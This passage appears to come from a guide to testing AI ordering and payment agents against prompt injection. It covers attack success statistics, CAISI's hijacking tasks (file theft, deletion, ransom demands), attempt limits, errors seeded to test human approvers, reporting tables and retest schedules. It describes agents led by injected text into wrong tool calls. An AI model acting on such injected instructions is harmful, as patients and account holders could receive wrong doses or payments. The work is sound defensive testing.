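These formulas assume that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. If testers try one attack 30 times on each of ten patients, and the result depends mostly on the patient, the 300 runs are closer to ten independent trials than to 300. Even with a clean result, the true rate could still be up to 26%. It is better to use 300 different combinations of patient, document and attack, and to repeat only some of them.

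CAISI tried five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt at each task to 80% with 25 attempts.

If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on all five tasks, at least one of 25 attempts at each task would almost always have succeeded. The average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, so at least one task must have been much harder. If the attempts were independent, each attempt at that task had no more than about a 6% chance of success. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly for this reason and partly because the tasks differ widely in the harm they cause. Hospitals should likewise report changed doses separately from changed drugs, and companies should report changed amounts separately from changed payees.

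Defenders can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. The financial assistant at Palo Alto Networks had no limit on the number of attempts. If software suspends a conversation after three blocked orders and alerts a person, an attacker who needs 100 attempts has a much harder task. Testers should check that the software does both, and that an attacker can't reset the count by starting a new chat.

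### Seeded errors for the approvers

To test the approvers, the hospital places seeded errors among the proposals they review. These errors should pass the range check, since those are the only errors approvers see in the working system. The wrong proposals from the paired runs are a good source.

One seeded error per 100 proposals is a reasonable compromise, because frequent errors make reviewers unusually alert and rare ones take a long time to give a result. If ten reviewers each handle 20 proposals a day, the hospital collects two results a day. It needs about 80 results to estimate a detection rate of around 70% to within 10 percentage points, which takes roughly eight weeks.

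Testing a single reviewer with the same number of seeded errors would take more than a year and a half. With only 30, a reviewer who stops 21 could have a true detection rate from about 50% to 85%. The test is therefore much better for judging the approval step than for ranking individual reviewers. If managers use it to punish individuals, reviewers also have a reason to reject anything unusual.

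**Blinding.** Reviewers should know that the hospital seeds errors, but not when. A seeded proposal has to look like any other, with a plausible patient name, a complete record and the usual timing. If every seeded proposal arrives at nine on Monday morning, reviewers will soon recognize them. The colleague who sets up the errors should not sit with the reviewers.

A hospital can use an invented patient to test a pharmacist who approves orders from a screen. A nurse would see that the bed is empty, so testing bedside checks requires a simulation with a mannequin or an actor.

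**Safe interception.** Nobody must receive a seeded dose, even if the reviewer approves it. The software can attach a hidden mark to each seeded proposal and stop anything with that mark after the approval step. A second barrier should work even if the mark is lost. For example, the pharmacy's dispensing system doesn't recognize the invented patient, or the payment goes to a test account that the bank connection rejects. The testers should try both barriers in the copy before using seeded errors in live work, and withdraw the errors if either barrier stops working.

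The software should reveal that the error is a test as soon as the reviewer decides or asks someone about it. Otherwise a careful pharmacist might spend 20 minutes trying to reach a doctor about a patient who doesn't exist while a real order waits.

**Detection rate.** A seeded error counts as caught only if the reviewer rejects the proposal or corrects the wrong value. Edits elsewhere don't count, since doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues often changed a faulty AI draft but left the error in. The hospital should also count how many correct proposals reviewers reject, because someone who rejects half of all proposals will stop many errors without necessarily noticing them.

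The software records how long each proposal stays open and how many the reviewer has handled in that session. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in their first 20 proposals but only 40% after the first 100, a shorter session may help more than another on-screen warning. The time a proposal stays open is only a rough measure of how long the reviewer spent checking it, because it can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone.

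The same method can compare two designs for the sign-off step. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, see the AI's explanation first, and the other half enter their own number before seeing the AI's number. If the second group catches clearly more errors, the hospital can decide whether the gain is worth the extra minutes.

### What to report

The report should give the counts behind each attack success rate, because the percentage alone doesn't show whether there was one error in ten tests or 100 in 1,000.

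| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions attempted | Share of attacked runs with a wrong tool call, minus the share in the paired runs without the attack |
| Wrong actions that passed the limits | Share of the wrong tool calls in attacked runs that the software let through |
| Errors caught by approvers | Share of seeded errors within the limits that reviewers rejected or corrected |
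| Wrong actions that took effect | Share of all attacked runs that changed the test record or ledger after every check |
| Size of the change | Median and largest change, upward and downward |
| Largest possible loss | Most money the agent could send in a day, or largest dose it could order, with the attacker in full control of the model |
| False blocks | Correct orders or payments that the software blocked, per 1,000 |
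| False rejections | Correct proposals that reviewers rejected, per 1,000 |
| Delay | Median and longest wait for a correct order or payment that the software blocked |
| Tasks completed under attack | Share of attacked runs in which the agent still did what the user asked |

It also helps to grade the wrong actions by how much harm they could do, as *MPIB* did with its separate rate for serious harm.

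False blocks deserve as much attention as missed errors. If a hospital has 3,000 AI orders a month and ten false blocks per 1,000, its pharmacists review 30 orders a month unnecessarily, and some of those patients wait for their medicine. If the rate climbs, staff will press for higher limits or find a way around the check. Harmless control orders like Leapfrog's are a simple way to measure false blocks, and the invented patients should include some with unusual but correct doses.

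The hospital should decide before the test which results would stop the launch. Even one dose above a hard limit getting through should stop it. The hospital could also set a minimum detection rate for the approvers and keep the assistant away from high-risk drugs until they reach it.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system that the testers examined.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
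|---|---|
| New or changed limit, drug, supplier or currency | Boundary tests for that entry |
| New version of the ordering or payment software | All boundary tests, including the unreachable limit table |
| New model or changed instructions | Paired runs |
| New tool or new permissions | Attempts to get around the limits, and paired runs with attacks written for the tool |
| New kind of document | Paired runs with injected text in that document |
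| New approval screen, or more approvals per person | Seeded errors |
| Successful attack or near miss | The same case, first to reproduce the failure and then to check the repair |

The boundary tests run unattended in minutes, so a hospital can repeat them every night. The paired runs require more resources, but running a small fixed set each day can reveal unannounced changes to a supplier's model. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how to start attack tests automatically whenever a model's version changes.

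Classen and colleagues recommend that hospitals test their ordering systems at least once a year, even when they know of no change. Co and colleagues want AI ordering tools to be tested in a similar way at least that often, because small changes in a hospital's data can gradually alter how the AI performs.

People learn a test when it is repeated. An early round of Leapfrog's test covered 214 hospitals, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Report Suggests Potential Dangers From Using Computerized Prescribing Systems* reports that their systems missed half of the test orders and a third of the potentially fatal ones. The results improved after the hospitals adjusted their systems and ran the test again. Much of the improvement was probably real, but a hospital can also improve its results by fixing only the errors it expects on the test. The testers should therefore write some new attacks and boundary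 cases for each round and keep them from the people who maintain the limits until the round is over.
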